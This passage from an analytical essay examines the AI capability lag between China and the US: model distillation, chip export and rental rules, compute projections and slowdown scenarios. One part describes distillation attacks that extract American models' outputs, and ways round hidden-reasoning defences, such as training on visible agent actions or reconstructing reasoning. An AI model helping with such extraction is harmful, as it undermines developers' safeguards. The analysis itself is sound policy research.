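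Using a teacher's answers well is also difficult. Lambert says researchers have often seen a student get worse after training on a particular teacher's answers, for reasons that were hard to predict. IAPS, a think tank that favours government action against distillation, acknowledges the same problem in *AI Distillation Attacks*.

These are good reasons to reject the idea that Chinese developers simply copy finished American models, but they don't rule out a large saving. In the earlier example, the teacher's solutions didn't replace the student's own reinforcement learning, but they let the student learn from 50 times as many questions. Lambert himself describes access to a rival's model as a shortcut to more compute, and says it is much easier to obtain than tens of thousands of smuggled chips. He was also writing in February, when the known volume of messages was less than a tenth of what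 Anthropic alleged in September.

A fourfold boost from distillation would explain nearly all of the difference between a 13-month lag and a six-month one. If the true lag is eight months, or if Chinese developers save a lot by doing less research, a twofold or threefold boost would be enough. The evidence supports an estimate of a several-fold boost, but not a much more precise one.

### Can a follower overtake?

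Hindustan Times compares China to a water-skier, who can sometimes move faster than the boat but can't pass it. A developer that relies on distillation has to wait for a stronger model to become available, then collect its answers, train on them and test the result. If collecting, training and testing took three months, the developer would always be at least three months behind on the skills it was copying. The shortest lag Epoch AI measured between Chinese and American models from 2023 to 2025 was four months.

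A constant lag is poor evidence for either distillation or a stable compute gap, because both could produce one. The America First Policy Institute sees the steady lag as a sign of a cycle of distillation. Epoch AI tentatively thinks the capability gap has been stable because the compute gap has been fairly stable. Even two developers that never learned from each other would stay a constant number of months apart if the ratio of their compute and the pace of progress stayed the same.

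A student model can surpass its teacher. Suppose the teacher has a 60% chance of solving each problem on any one attempt, and its attempts are independent. In eight attempts at a problem, it will produce at least one correct solution 99.9% of the time. If a program can pick out the correct solutions, the student learns from much better answers than the teacher usually gives. The student can then improve further through its own reinforcement learning. Lambert points out that a version of Anthropic's mid-sized model, Sonnet, was once better than its larger model, Opus, and thinks Anthropic achieved this largely by distilling Opus well.

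In that example, a single company had all of its own compute and full access to both models. As a Chinese developer caught up by distillation, it would have less to learn from American models, and its shortage of chips would matter more. To get ahead and stay ahead, it would need better methods of its own or much more compute. Catching up could still help, because a developer close behind the leader needs a smaller breakthrough to pass it.

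Some Chinese executives worry about depending on imitation. AI Under Heaven reports that Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, has banned its AI division from distilling models made outside the company. The Information reported that Zhang wanted to avoid trouble with the White House. But LatePost, a Chinese outlet, reported him saying that copying Claude's abilities could narrow the gap while making it hard to surpass the leader. Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, warned in July 2024 that China would always be a follower unless it learned to originate as well as imitate.

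If ByteDance follows the ban, its future models will give some indication of how much distillation matters. They won't settle the question, because ByteDance has far more chips than companies such as DeepSeek or Moonshot.

### Attempts to block distillation

Anthropic and OpenAI strengthened their defences against distillation in the second half of 2026. Both now hide their models' full reasoning and use automated systems to detect attempts to extract it. Anthropic also charges for requests that its models refuse because they look like distillation.

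Anthropic says early evidence suggests that the measures have cut the amount of data distillers collect by 90–99%. OpenAI reports that its own testers used to recover hidden reasoning in 54% of attempts and now succeed in under 1%. Both companies are judging their own defences, and Anthropic can count only the distillation it detects. Hindustan Times reports that the measures may also cost Anthropic 5–7% of its revenue, so the company has a reason to relax them if they don't work.

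Cutting the data by 99% would reduce the benefit by less than 99%. One per cent of the 180 million messages in the September report is 1.8 million. At 10,000 tokens each, they would contain 18 billion tokens, more than four times what DeepSeek used to distil R1 into the Qwen models. But DeepSeek's examples included full reasoning, and answers without it are usually less useful on hard problems. Anthropic doesn't expect its measures to work indefinitely. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical measures alone are unlikely to remove the incentive to distil.

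Tom's Hardware reported in late November that hidden reasoning was hampering DeepSeek. But Washington was also restricting Chinese companies' access to rented chips that autumn, so the wider gap on the Artificial Analysis index can't be attributed to the new defences alone.

Defences against distillation would take time to have their full effect, because even if a Chinese developer stopped improving, its lag would grow by only one month each month. If IFP is right that the lag without distillation would be 13 months instead of 6.5, defences introduced in October 2026 could not have had their full effect before spring 2027.

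## Have hardware restrictions slowed Chinese AI development?

US restrictions on AI chips have probably slowed Chinese developers, but nobody has measured by how much. The most direct evidence is from November 2026, when the US restricted the renting of chips abroad and Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, told investors that its next model would take longer. Evidence from the previous four years is harder to interpret because Chinese companies got around most of the rules.

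### Four years of rules and gaps

On 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment, as its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) recounts. The chip limit covered only chips that were both powerful and fast at exchanging data with other chips, so Nvidia could still sell China chips with slower links, such as the H800s on which DeepSeek trained V3.

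In October 2023 BIS replaced its limit on link speed with one on performance density (processing power relative to chip size) and extended licensing to 43 countries through which chips might reach China (Mondaq, *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*). BIS also required licences for chips sold anywhere in the world "for an entity" headquartered in China. This stopped Chinese companies from ordering chips through foreign subsidiaries, but the industry generally understood that they could still rent chips owned by others. Demand moved to data centres in neighbouring countries, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips (National Law Review, *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, 2026).

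The US began restricting exports of high-bandwidth memory in December 2024, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. On the same day, BIS added 140 organisations to its Entity List of foreign buyers that need a licence. Heim (RAND, 2025) says that news of the memory rule leaked in July 2024 and that Chinese firms stockpiled several years' supply in the months before it was issued.

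The US government then changed its policy more than once. Nvidia had designed the H20, a chip better suited to running models than to training them, to stay within the 2023 limits. The government stopped its sale in April 2025 and agreed in July to let sales resume. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened the rules for the more powerful H200. It introduced case-by-case review of licence applications for such chips, which BIS had previously presumed it would refuse.

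Beijing, which wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, then effectively blocked H200 imports. Hindustan Times reports that many H200s are now said to be sitting in Hong Kong.

### The rule on renting

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 applies to rented chips. According to BIS (2026), it is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the restrictions on buying chips.

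National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies headquartered in China access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The rule also covers access by companies from Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo, and it counts data centres that share work as one. It applies to chips already installed too, so an operator needs permission before it starts serving Chinese customers on that scale. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that a company cannot avoid the rule by training a model itself and supplying it to a Chinese firm.

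A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. For an H100 that is 989 × 16, or about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 750 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same figure. At 40% utilisation, 750 H100s could do about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, or 70% of the pre-training compute for DeepSeek-V3. A run the size of Grok 4's would need over 200 times as many chips. Chinese developers can therefore still rent enough chips without a licence for experiments and small models, but not for a frontier run.

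BIS will consider licence applications case by case, and the rule exempts recommender systems, such as those that choose which products or videos to show. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule separately requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer belongs to an American company that meets reporting requirements.

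BIS may have to defend the rule in court. It now says that the 2023 rule already prohibited these rentals. But WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had earlier advised that selling computing capacity was not subject to export rules, and had asked Congress for legal authority over remote access. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls some of the agency's claims about past rentals contestable.

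### What Chinese companies say

Tencent's executives have given the clearest first-hand account. On a call with analysts on 18 November, the company's president, Martin Lau, said the new restrictions would affect training and probably slow the development of its next model, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent says new US chip curbs won’t hurt cloud revenue*. As an executive of a listed company, Lau had legal reasons not to mislead investors, and the news was unwelcome to them. But his statement also gives Tencent an excuse if the next model disappoints.

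Lau's statement is easy to check. The Chinese news site ifeng reports that Tencent released a major version of its Hunyuan model every two months on average in 2026, so a serious delay should be visible early in 2027.

Tencent had sounded much more comfortable in August 2025, when it said it had enough chips to train models for several years, but it kept looking for more. ServerNews' *Tencent* reports that a Japanese company was to supply it with tens of thousands of restricted Nvidia chips, and that in October 2026 it arranged to rent 100,000 chips from the American company Oracle. Even if the Oracle chips were no faster than H100s, they could have done 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, more than 90 times V3's pre-training compute. Oracle withdrew from the deal in November. The timing suggests that it did so because of the rule, although it may have had other reasons.

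Other evidence from Tencent suggests that the shortage was not equally severe everywhere. In 2025, the company held back chips from its cloud customers for its own use. The Business Times' *Tencent Q3 revenue growth slows, cloud unit benefits from AI demand* reports that in the quarter before the new rule, Tencent put more compute into renting chips to customers. A company that badly needed training compute would not normally do that, unless the chips it rented out were poorly suited to training.

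Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has warned that the company's shortage of computing power could get worse over the next two years. He also says Alibaba is training its next Qwen models on chips from its subsidiary T-Head. His warning is first-hand, but Alibaba has something to gain from it, because a shortage of Nvidia chips makes T-Head's chips more valuable. Ganglani (2026) reports in *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* that both companies are now counting on domestic chips to grow their cloud businesses.

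The best-known statement from a smaller developer dates from July 2024, when Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek told the Chinese outlet 36Kr that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. This was six months before R1 made DeepSeek famous, and he had little reason to lobby Washington. Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, has been more optimistic. When Elon Musk predicted in June 2026 that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's Fable in early 2027, Tang replied that it would not take that long. Z.ai loses money and depends on investors, so Tang has good reason to sound confident.

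Reports of trouble with Huawei's chips rely more on anonymous sources. The Financial Times reported in August 2025, citing unnamed people, that DeepSeek had tried to train R1's successor on Huawei chips, run into repeated technical problems and gone back to Nvidia's, which delayed the release. If this is right, American controls were only part of the cause of the delay, because DeepSeek still had Nvidia chips and, according to the same report, Chinese officials had encouraged it to use Huawei's. DeepSeek is reportedly training its next flagship on Huawei chips again, so the quality and timing of that model will show whether the problems have eased.

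Reactions since November 2026 have mostly come from investors and analysts. In The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, Bob Chen, a Shanghai venture capitalist, called the combined effect of the rental rule and American defences against distillation a short-term "total lockdown". The founder of a Chinese educational software company told the newspaper that firms like his had hardly noticed, because very few of them train their own models. The accounts are compatible, since the rule was designed to affect large training runs.

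It is too early for these effects to show up in model scores. Data centres can apply for licences until February, and a model trained on rented chips before then might not come out until spring. The first models that Chinese developers plan and train entirely under the new rule will probably appear in the second half of 2027.

### Why the effect is hard to isolate

Researchers have to compare China's AI progress with a guess about what it would have been with free access to American chips after 2022. The nearest substitute for that guess would be a similar country without restrictions, but no other country outside the United States has as many capable AI developers.

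Even the period under controls is a poor test of strict controls, because enforcement was so patchy. Heim's list of failures includes the H800, the leaked memory rule, the dies that Huawei obtained from TSMC through a proxy, and Chinese chipmakers on the Entity List that built physical bridges to neighbouring unlisted plants so they could use equipment there. DeepSeek could train V3 on H800s because the rule was badly written, so V3's success is weak evidence of how DeepSeek would have managed without those chips.

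Some restrictions were barely enforced. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce it. Another rule, which extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, took effect in September 2025, but BIS suspended it in November after trade talks with China, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (2025). As late as June 2026, BIS confirmed that Chinese-headquartered companies needed licences wherever they operated, but told legitimate data centres that they could keep using the chips they had, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

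Stockpiles also delay the effect of restrictions. A company can keep training for years on chips it bought before a rule came in, and it starts to fall behind only as its competitors install newer ones. A study of Chinese models in the year after a new rule will therefore tend to find no effect.

Part of the shortage in 2026 was China's own choice, because Beijing resisted H200 imports. Earlier American controls had convinced Beijing that relying on American suppliers was dangerous, and it might not have resisted the imports otherwise, so it is unclear how much of this shortage to blame on Washington.

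Even without hardware restrictions, Chinese developers would have less compute than American ones, because most of them have less money. Cheaper and better chips would have helped MiniMax and Z.ai, but would not have closed the spending gap with Anthropic, which spent more than ten times as much as the two combined.

Tencent, by contrast, spent 81.4 billion yuan (about $12 billion) on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the whole of 2025. Caixin's *腾讯投入AI拉低利润 算力投入持续至2028年* (2026) reports that Tencent's heavy spending on compute will continue until 2028. Access to chips probably limits a company with that much to spend more than money does. The controls may also worsen poorer developers' financial problems. According to Hindustan Times, the small laboratories have to keep releasing new models to raise funds, so a delay caused by a lack of chips can leave them without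 money for the next model.

### What the steady lag shows

Chinese models lagged by a steady seven months or so on average from 2023 to 2025, which critics sometimes take as proof that the controls failed. The lag does show that the controls did not stop Chinese developers from adding compute. If the controls had frozen Chinese training compute at its 2022 level while American training compute grew fivefold a year, the lag would have grown, according to the lag formula, by about seven and a half months every year, or almost two years by the end of 2025. Instead, it stayed steady.

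But the steady lag does not show how long the lag would have been without controls. At the growth rates used earlier, each doubling of the compute gap adds about three months to the lag. The table works backwards from a seven-month lag.

| Assumed effect of controls on the compute gap | Lag there would have been without them |
|---|---|
| None | 7 months |
| Doubled it | about 4 months |
| Quadrupled it | less than 1 month |

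The seven-month gap that Epoch AI measured is consistent with every row in the table. The last row probably exaggerates the effect of the controls, because Chinese developers would have gained less from distillation if they had been closer to the frontier. The controls may also have encouraged Chinese developers to find more efficient methods, which would make the true effect smaller than the table suggests. There is no good evidence for choosing one row over another, though the first is hard to reconcile with four years of smuggling hardware and renting it abroad, since companies would not have gone to so much trouble if they could have got what they needed without it.

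### Looking at total capacity

Heim argued in spring 2025 that the hardware shortage would limit how many Chinese developers could work at the frontier, how many models they could train at once, and how many people could use the results. He thought the quality of China's best models was a poor measure of the shortage's effect. He expected them to match American models that year, since China still had enough hardware to train a flagship model.

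His main example is AI systems that do office work. A country's chips limit how many of these "virtual employees" it can run. With about ten times as much compute as China, the United States could run about ten times as many, in both research and ordinary business. China would also have fewer chips and AI services to sell abroad, which would limit its influence over other countries.

Some of the evidence fits the pattern Heim described. In 2025, Tencent kept chips for itself and its cloud customers went without, while its own models continued to improve. But several Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, have produced models near the frontier, so the shortage has not reduced the field to one or two developers. And in November 2026, Tencent reported almost the opposite of Heim's pattern. Its chief strategy officer, James Mitchell, said that cloud revenue would hold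 up because the business mostly runs finished models, which need a "surprisingly limited number" of domestic chips. He said the training of the next model would suffer instead.

Two differences help explain this. The November rule targets large rented clusters, which Chinese companies used mainly for training, while Heim was writing about the total supply. Mitchell was also reassuring shareholders about one company's revenue, a much narrower matter than how much AI a whole economy can use. Heim's argument remains plausible, but a fair test would compare how much AI work each country does, and nobody publishes reliable figures for that.

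### The dispute over policy

Supporters of export controls argue that the controls work when the government enforces them. For years, Chinese companies rented or smuggled the chips they could not buy legally, and these chips supply over two-fifths of China's compute. Within days of the rule on renting, Tencent announced a delay. Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement against renting and smuggling, and an end to H200 licences, would increase the American lead in total compute in 2027 from sixfold to twelvefold. If the gap between leading laboratories also doubled, the formula implies that Chinese laboratories would fall about three months further behind.

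Some supporters, including Anthropic, think those months could matter a great deal because they expect AI systems to do more and more of the work of building their successors, which could make a lead at the right moment decisive. They also argue that American developers can slow down for safety only if China does too. As with distillation, Anthropic has a commercial interest in the policy.

Nvidia's Jensen Huang and other critics expect AI to develop more gradually, with no brief period in which a lead is decisive. They think controls push China to build its own chip industry sooner and waste the influence that comes from being China's supplier. Nvidia loses sales under the controls, but Chinese executives and investors also expect them to speed up China's self-reliance. Lau expects the November rule to help domestic chips develop faster, and Chen calls it "a huge boost". Huawei's share of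 the Chinese market for AI processors roughly doubled in two years, to a fifth in 2025. The bank UBS thinks domestic companies could supply almost 90% of the market in 2028, up from 40% in 2025.

However, a higher market share is weak evidence of a stronger industry. If Chinese companies made 40 of every 100 AI processors sold in China and foreign supply then fell from 60 to about four, the domestic share would rise to 90% even if Chinese output stayed the same. Extra demand also does little to solve the problems that limit Huawei's output, which are a lack of advanced chipmaking machines and low yields of high-bandwidth memory.

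Switching to Huawei's chips may help more with software. Each Chinese laboratory that moves its training to them will find and fix faults in the programs that run the chips, which makes the move easier for the next laboratory. Zhang Yi, who runs the Chinese research firm iiMedia, predicts that the shift will be irreversible once domestic chips and software work well together. If he is right, lifting the controls later would not bring all of Nvidia's Chinese customers back.

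Supporters of the controls reply that Beijing would pursue self-reliance anyway, and its refusal of the H200 is evidence for this. But Chinese companies did not give up American chips when their government discouraged imports. Tencent arranged to rent 100,000 chips from Oracle nine months after Washington opened the way for H200 sales. While companies depended on such deals, the United States could have monitored what they were doing, set conditions, or threatened to cut them off. Critics have a reasonable case that strict controls use up this influence. The value of that influence depends on whether Washington would have carried out such a threat and how long Chinese companies would have remained dependent.

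Rhodium Group extends its two 2027 scenarios to 2030, and the projections help show how much the argument about self-reliance matters.

| American lead in 2030 | Chinese chip output grows slowly | Chinese chip output grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Renting through American cloud companies | 5x | 3x |
| Strict enforcement | 17x | 5x |

If the critics are completely right, strict controls cause fast growth in Chinese chipmaking, and a permissive policy would have kept growth slow. The American lead in 2030 would then be fivefold under either policy. Strict enforcement would still have given the United States a larger lead in 2027, twelvefold rather than sevenfold, but China would end the decade with a strong chip industry of its own, and American companies would have lost years of sales. If controls have little effect on the growth of Chinese chipmaking, strict enforcement leaves a larger American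 lead in both years.

Both of Rhodium Group's scenarios require Washington to prevent chip smuggling and unregulated renting, since Chinese companies have no reason to accept an American cloud provider's conditions if they can get the same chips elsewhere without conditions. Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is an inconsistent policy between the two. Such a policy would still give Beijing reasons to replace American chips while leaving Chinese developers with ways to obtain them.

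## Will the same hardware gap matter more or less in the coming years?

The American lead in hardware will probably hold steady or grow over the next two or three years. After that, the lead depends mainly on how many chips China can make. The number of months by which a given hardware lead puts a country ahead in AI capability could also change. The largest unknown is whether AI systems will soon do most of the work of improving AI, because they need chips both to run and to test their ideas.

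### Projected gaps in months

The table converts Rhodium Group's projections into months of lag, using the lag formula and assuming that effective compute grows 13-fold a year. The projections cover a permissive policy on renting and strict enforcement.

| Policy and growth of Chinese chip output | Gap in 2027 | Implied lag | Gap in 2030 | Implied lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive, slow growth | 7x | 9 months | 5x | 7.5 months |
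| Permissive, fast growth | 7x | 9 months | 3x | 5 months |
| Strict, slow growth | 12x | 11.5 months | 17x | 13 months |
| Strict, fast growth | 12x | 11.5 months | 5x | 7.5 months |

These lags leave out distillation, and Rhodium Group compares national totals instead of leading laboratories, so the differences between rows are more useful than the lags themselves. In 2027, strict enforcement would double the hardware gap from 6x to 12x and add three months to the lag. Chinese chip production has a larger effect by 2030, when the difference between slow and fast growth changes the lag by almost six months under strict enforcement.

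Enforcement may set China back by more than three months. The formula measures how much further back Chinese models would fall on the leader's path, but China's compute grows more slowly than the leader's. In October 2026, according to ServerNews, the Institute for Progress (IFP) forecast that China's supply would grow 1.9-fold in 2027, from 4.6 million to 8.8 million H100 equivalents. With methods improving 2.7-fold a year, China's effective compute would grow about fivefold. At that rate, if China lost half its chips, it would reach any given capability about five months later.

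Having fewer chips for experiments could also hold back Chinese methods. If halving China's compute also left its methods a third less efficient, the effective gap would triple rather than double, and the lag would grow by five months instead of three.

Enforcement would also affect the chips that matter most for large training runs. IFP's forecast predates the November rule on renting, and over 40% of the growth it expected came from chips rented abroad. ChinaTalk estimates that, by the end of 2028, every ten percentage points of China's rented compute that the rule stops would delay China's compute for frontier training by a little over a month. It expects a smaller delay in capability.

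The rule's effect depends largely on how the government applies the exemption for recommender systems. The company that runs the two largest rented sites in Malaysia gets 69% of its revenue from a customer that ChinaTalk thinks is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. If ByteDance can describe most of its computing as video recommendation, the rule will stop much less.

### AI systems that do AI research

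If an AI model can do a researcher's work, a developer with more chips can run more copies of it. The experiments those copies propose also need chips. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) argues that "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage" in this way.

Suppose a leader has 16 times a follower's compute and both have equally good methods. If AI researchers then improve the leader's methods fivefold a year and the follower's 2.7-fold, and no methods leak between them, the leader's methods will be 3.4 times as efficient as the follower's after two years. The gap in effective compute will have grown from 16-fold to 55-fold, although the ratio of chips has not changed.

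If the follower learned every new method immediately, the effective gap would stay at 16-fold. With training compute still growing fivefold a year, the lag would fall from 13 months to about ten, because the follower would share in the faster progress. Automated research therefore increases the value of hardware only if the leader can keep some of the results to itself.

There is good evidence that AI systems are taking over more research tasks. Anthropic reports that its Claude models write over 80% of the code it adds to its systems. IFP describes an Anthropic experiment on an open problem in AI safety, in which the models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers improved it by 23% in a similar time. In METR's simple forecast, AI does more than 99% of AI research and development tasks by 2032.

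The evidence that this work speeds up AI progress is much weaker. Anthropic's tests suggest that its Mythos models started a steeper trend, but Epoch AI's independent scores showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. IFP also thinks full automation might only maintain the current rate of progress, for example if useful training data ran short. In April, Epoch AI described the gains from using AI in research as perhaps noticeable but not game-changing, and expected that to change within a few years.

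Nobody has shown that automating AI research is already widening the gap between American and Chinese models. As long as the best American models are sold publicly, Chinese developers can use them for research too, which Anthropic has complained about, but they still need chips to run the experiments.

### Models and training that followers cannot copy

A leader could take that assistant away by keeping its best models for itself or for selected customers. Epoch AI lists this as one way distillation could stop working. Anthropic already gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April 2026, and by 30 November it had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

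It is not yet clear that developers are holding models back for longer than they used to. SemiAnalysis points out that OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 before releasing it. By its estimate, 114 days passed between the end of Mythos's training and the release of Fable 5.

Hiding part of a model's output protects it less than withholding the model. When a programmer uses Claude through Anthropic's paid interface, the model's reasoning is hidden, but ChinaTalk notes that its actions, such as editing a file or running a test, remain visible. A Chinese developer can train on those actions and check the resulting programs automatically. Researchers have also trained models to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and student models trained on these reconstructions improved greatly.

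The growth of reinforcement learning may also increase the compute a follower needs. According to SemiAnalysis estimates cited by Qian, a researcher at GovAI, pre-training's share of the compute used by OpenAI and Anthropic fell from 67% in early 2024 to a projected 7% by late 2026, as post-training grew to more than half. A follower can skip pre-training by downloading an open-weight model, but it has to run most of the reinforcement learning on its own chips.

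So far, this has not stopped followers from catching up. SemiAnalysis found that open models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model, but only about five to six months to match the first models that worked well as agents, even though agents depend more on reinforcement learning. But SemiAnalysis chose the models and tests for each period itself, and it still prefers the closed model Fable for daily work.

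### Chips for serving users

Developers also need chips to run finished models for customers, whose payments help buy the next generation of hardware. SemiAnalysis estimates that Anthropic has added more than $65 billion in annualised revenue since it released its coding agent, Claude Code, in May 2025. A Chinese developer with an equally good model but too few chips could not serve as many users and would collect less data from their work. ChinaTalk makes the same point about stolen or distilled models, which still need chips to run.

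Chinese developers can get around part of this by publishing their models and letting others run them. Fireworks, an American company that hosts open models, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day in August 2026, twice what OpenAI's service for programmers had handled in late March. But much of the money and data then goes to the hosting company. The link between revenue and chips is well established, but no one has measured how many months it adds to the American lead in capability.

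### Could the lead reach two years?

In May 2026, Anthropic claimed that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if they closed the gaps in chip controls and stopped distillation. Anthropic would benefit commercially from both measures. It cites a study estimating that, under tighter restrictions, the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. If effective compute grows 13-fold a year, that advantage equals a lead of 11 months, close to the lower end of Anthropic's range.

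The upper end, a 24-month lag, is much harder to reach because it requires a 169-fold gap in effective compute, compared with 13-fold for a 12-month lag. Chips alone are very unlikely to produce a gap that large by 2028, so the leaders would also need much better methods that they kept secret.

There is also little time for the lag to grow. Chinese models were about seven months behind in mid-2026. For the lag to reach 24 months by mid-2028, Chinese developers would have to make only seven months' worth of frontier progress in those two years. A 12-month lag would require a much smaller slowdown, to 19 months' worth of progress.

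### Diminishing returns

Extra compute might also simply stop being worth much. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, compare a leader whose spending on training grows 3.6-fold a year with a developer that always spends $1,000. Chips get 1.4 times and methods 2.8 times as efficient each year for both. They predict each side's loss (its error in predicting text) from its effective compute C:

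loss = 1070 × C^−0.155 + 1.7

The two developers start level, but the leader's loss falls faster at first, and the difference peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years. By then most of the leader's removable loss is gone, so each further increase in compute lowers its loss by less, while cheaper chips and better methods continue to help the small developer. After ten years the leader spends over 300,000 times as much, but the difference in loss has shrunk to 0.09.

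The same formula applies to a follower that grows as fast as the leader. If the compute gap stays at 16-fold and effective compute grows 13-fold a year on both sides, the difference in loss falls by a third each year, but the lag stays at 13 months.

The real-world evidence for convergence is thin. Gundlach and colleagues found that cheap models had moved closer to the best ones on the MMLU-Pro exam. But when they compared models by number of parameters, a rough substitute for training compute, the gap seemed steady or growing. *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, another 2025 paper, calculates that a tenfold increase in compute now adds only one or two points on MMLU-Pro. But its curve levels off near 95%, so the gains are small partly because models have little room left to improve on the test.

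*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same research group, shows that the result depends on the measure. If both sides keep improving, their scores must eventually converge on any measure with a maximum, but may never converge on one without, such as the length of task a model can complete.

Suppose a task consists of independent steps, and a model fails if it gets any step wrong. The table compares a leader with a follower that makes twice as many mistakes, before and after both cut their mistakes tenfold.

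| | Mistakes per step | Success on a 100-step task | Longest task completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader, before | 0.1% | 90% | 693 steps |
| Follower, before | 0.2% | 82% | 346 steps |
| Leader, after | 0.01% | 99% | 6,931 steps |
| Follower, after | 0.02% | 98% | 3,465 steps |

A company that only needs the 100-step task would stop caring which model it used, but one that wanted to hand over whole projects would see the leader's advantage grow from about 350 steps to 3,500. Fogelson and colleagues conclude that chip controls can only delay a rival on abilities with a natural ceiling, but can sustain a gap on those without one. Even where scores must eventually converge, the leader may pull further ahead for years first.

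Diminishing returns to compute are well established for prediction error, but they are a much weaker guide to what reinforcement learning can add, as the 2025 paper acknowledges, because models trained that way can learn things that no human text contains. Competition is another exception, since a slightly better hacker or trader may win most of the time.

### Chinese chips and American electricity

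Faster Chinese chip production would reduce the gap itself. VnEconomy's *Trung Quốc sẽ tự chủ 76% chip GPU AI sau 4 năm* reports Morgan Stanley's forecast that China will make 76% of its own AI chips by 2030, up from 33% in 2024. The bank expects China's advanced production to rise from 8,000 wafers a month last year to 50,000 in 2030, with about half of the chips usable. SemiAnalysis forecast 60,000 for SMIC alone in 2026, so the two forecasts must measure different things.

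Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* reports that CNAS put SMIC's yield at 26% in September 2026. If yields rose to 50% and the number of wafers grew as Morgan Stanley expects, China would make about 12 times as many working chips in 2030 as in 2025. That is 1.6-fold growth a year, not counting improvements to each chip, whereas frontier training compute has been growing fivefold a year.

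McGuire calculated that Huawei's output of computing power would fall to 2% of Nvidia's in 2027, even if Huawei doubled the number of chips it made that year. Huawei has since brought forward its next training chip, the Ascend 960DT, by three quarters to early 2027. Epoch AI still expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030.

Sources also disagree on whether Chinese developers can already train their largest models without American chips. Harvard Kennedy School says that DeepSeek did not train V4 on Nvidia hardware, while Anthropic cites US government and media reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model, as of May 2026, on banned American chips.

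The United States could also run short of electricity. Heffernan reports a Morgan Stanley estimate that American data centres will be 49 gigawatts short by 2028, nearly as much as the 56 gigawatts SemiAnalysis expected them to have at the end of 2026. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, SemiAnalysis' founder, Patel, does not expect American power to be a problem. He thinks the main limit by 2030 will be the supply of chipmaking machines from ASML. Even if a power shortage halved the compute the United States could otherwise use, the formula implies a loss of only about three months.

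China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but as Qian argues, it cannot turn the surplus into computing power without more advanced chips and memory.

### If the United States slowed down

Some American developers want to slow down. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and safety. He also wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model can help build its successor. Freedom Bunker quotes him as calling the delay to pre-training "very substantial", because the United States is rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of China.

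ChinaTalk concluded in December 2026 that the United States would lose part of its lead, but probably not all of it, if its government slowed AI development by limiting the compute developers use or how far they automate research.

The lag formula supports that conclusion for moderate limits. If the leading American developers gave up half their compute, they would fall back about three months. Giving up three-quarters would set them back about 6.5 months, roughly the whole measured lead. Most safety rules would cause a much shorter delay. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay from November 2025, estimates that they would use 1–2% of American compute. Under the formula, losing 2% would set developers back about three days.

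A permanent freeze would be more serious than a single cut. If American laboratories stopped adding chips and Chinese laboratories' computing capacity kept growing 1.9-fold a year, a 16-fold hardware gap would close in a little over four years. Chinese models would catch up sooner if distillation still helped them.

In ChinaTalk's other scenario, American developers keep building models at full speed but test them longer before release. Suppose an American company releases a model two months after finishing it, and a Chinese company matches it seven months after the release. The true lag is nine months. Suppose also that the Chinese company would have needed 13 months without American models to learn from.

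If the American company waits another six months, the model comes out in month eight. The Chinese company can no longer gain much from copying it, so it reaches the same level on its own in month 13. The public sees the lag shrink from seven months to five, but the true lag has grown from nine months to 13.

That result depends on all the leading American developers waiting, on nobody stealing the model in the meantime, and on IFP's uncertain estimate of how much distillation helps. As ChinaTalk acknowledges, holding models back would not slow the growth of capabilities inside American companies, which is what many supporters of a slowdown worry about.

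### What a month of lag is worth

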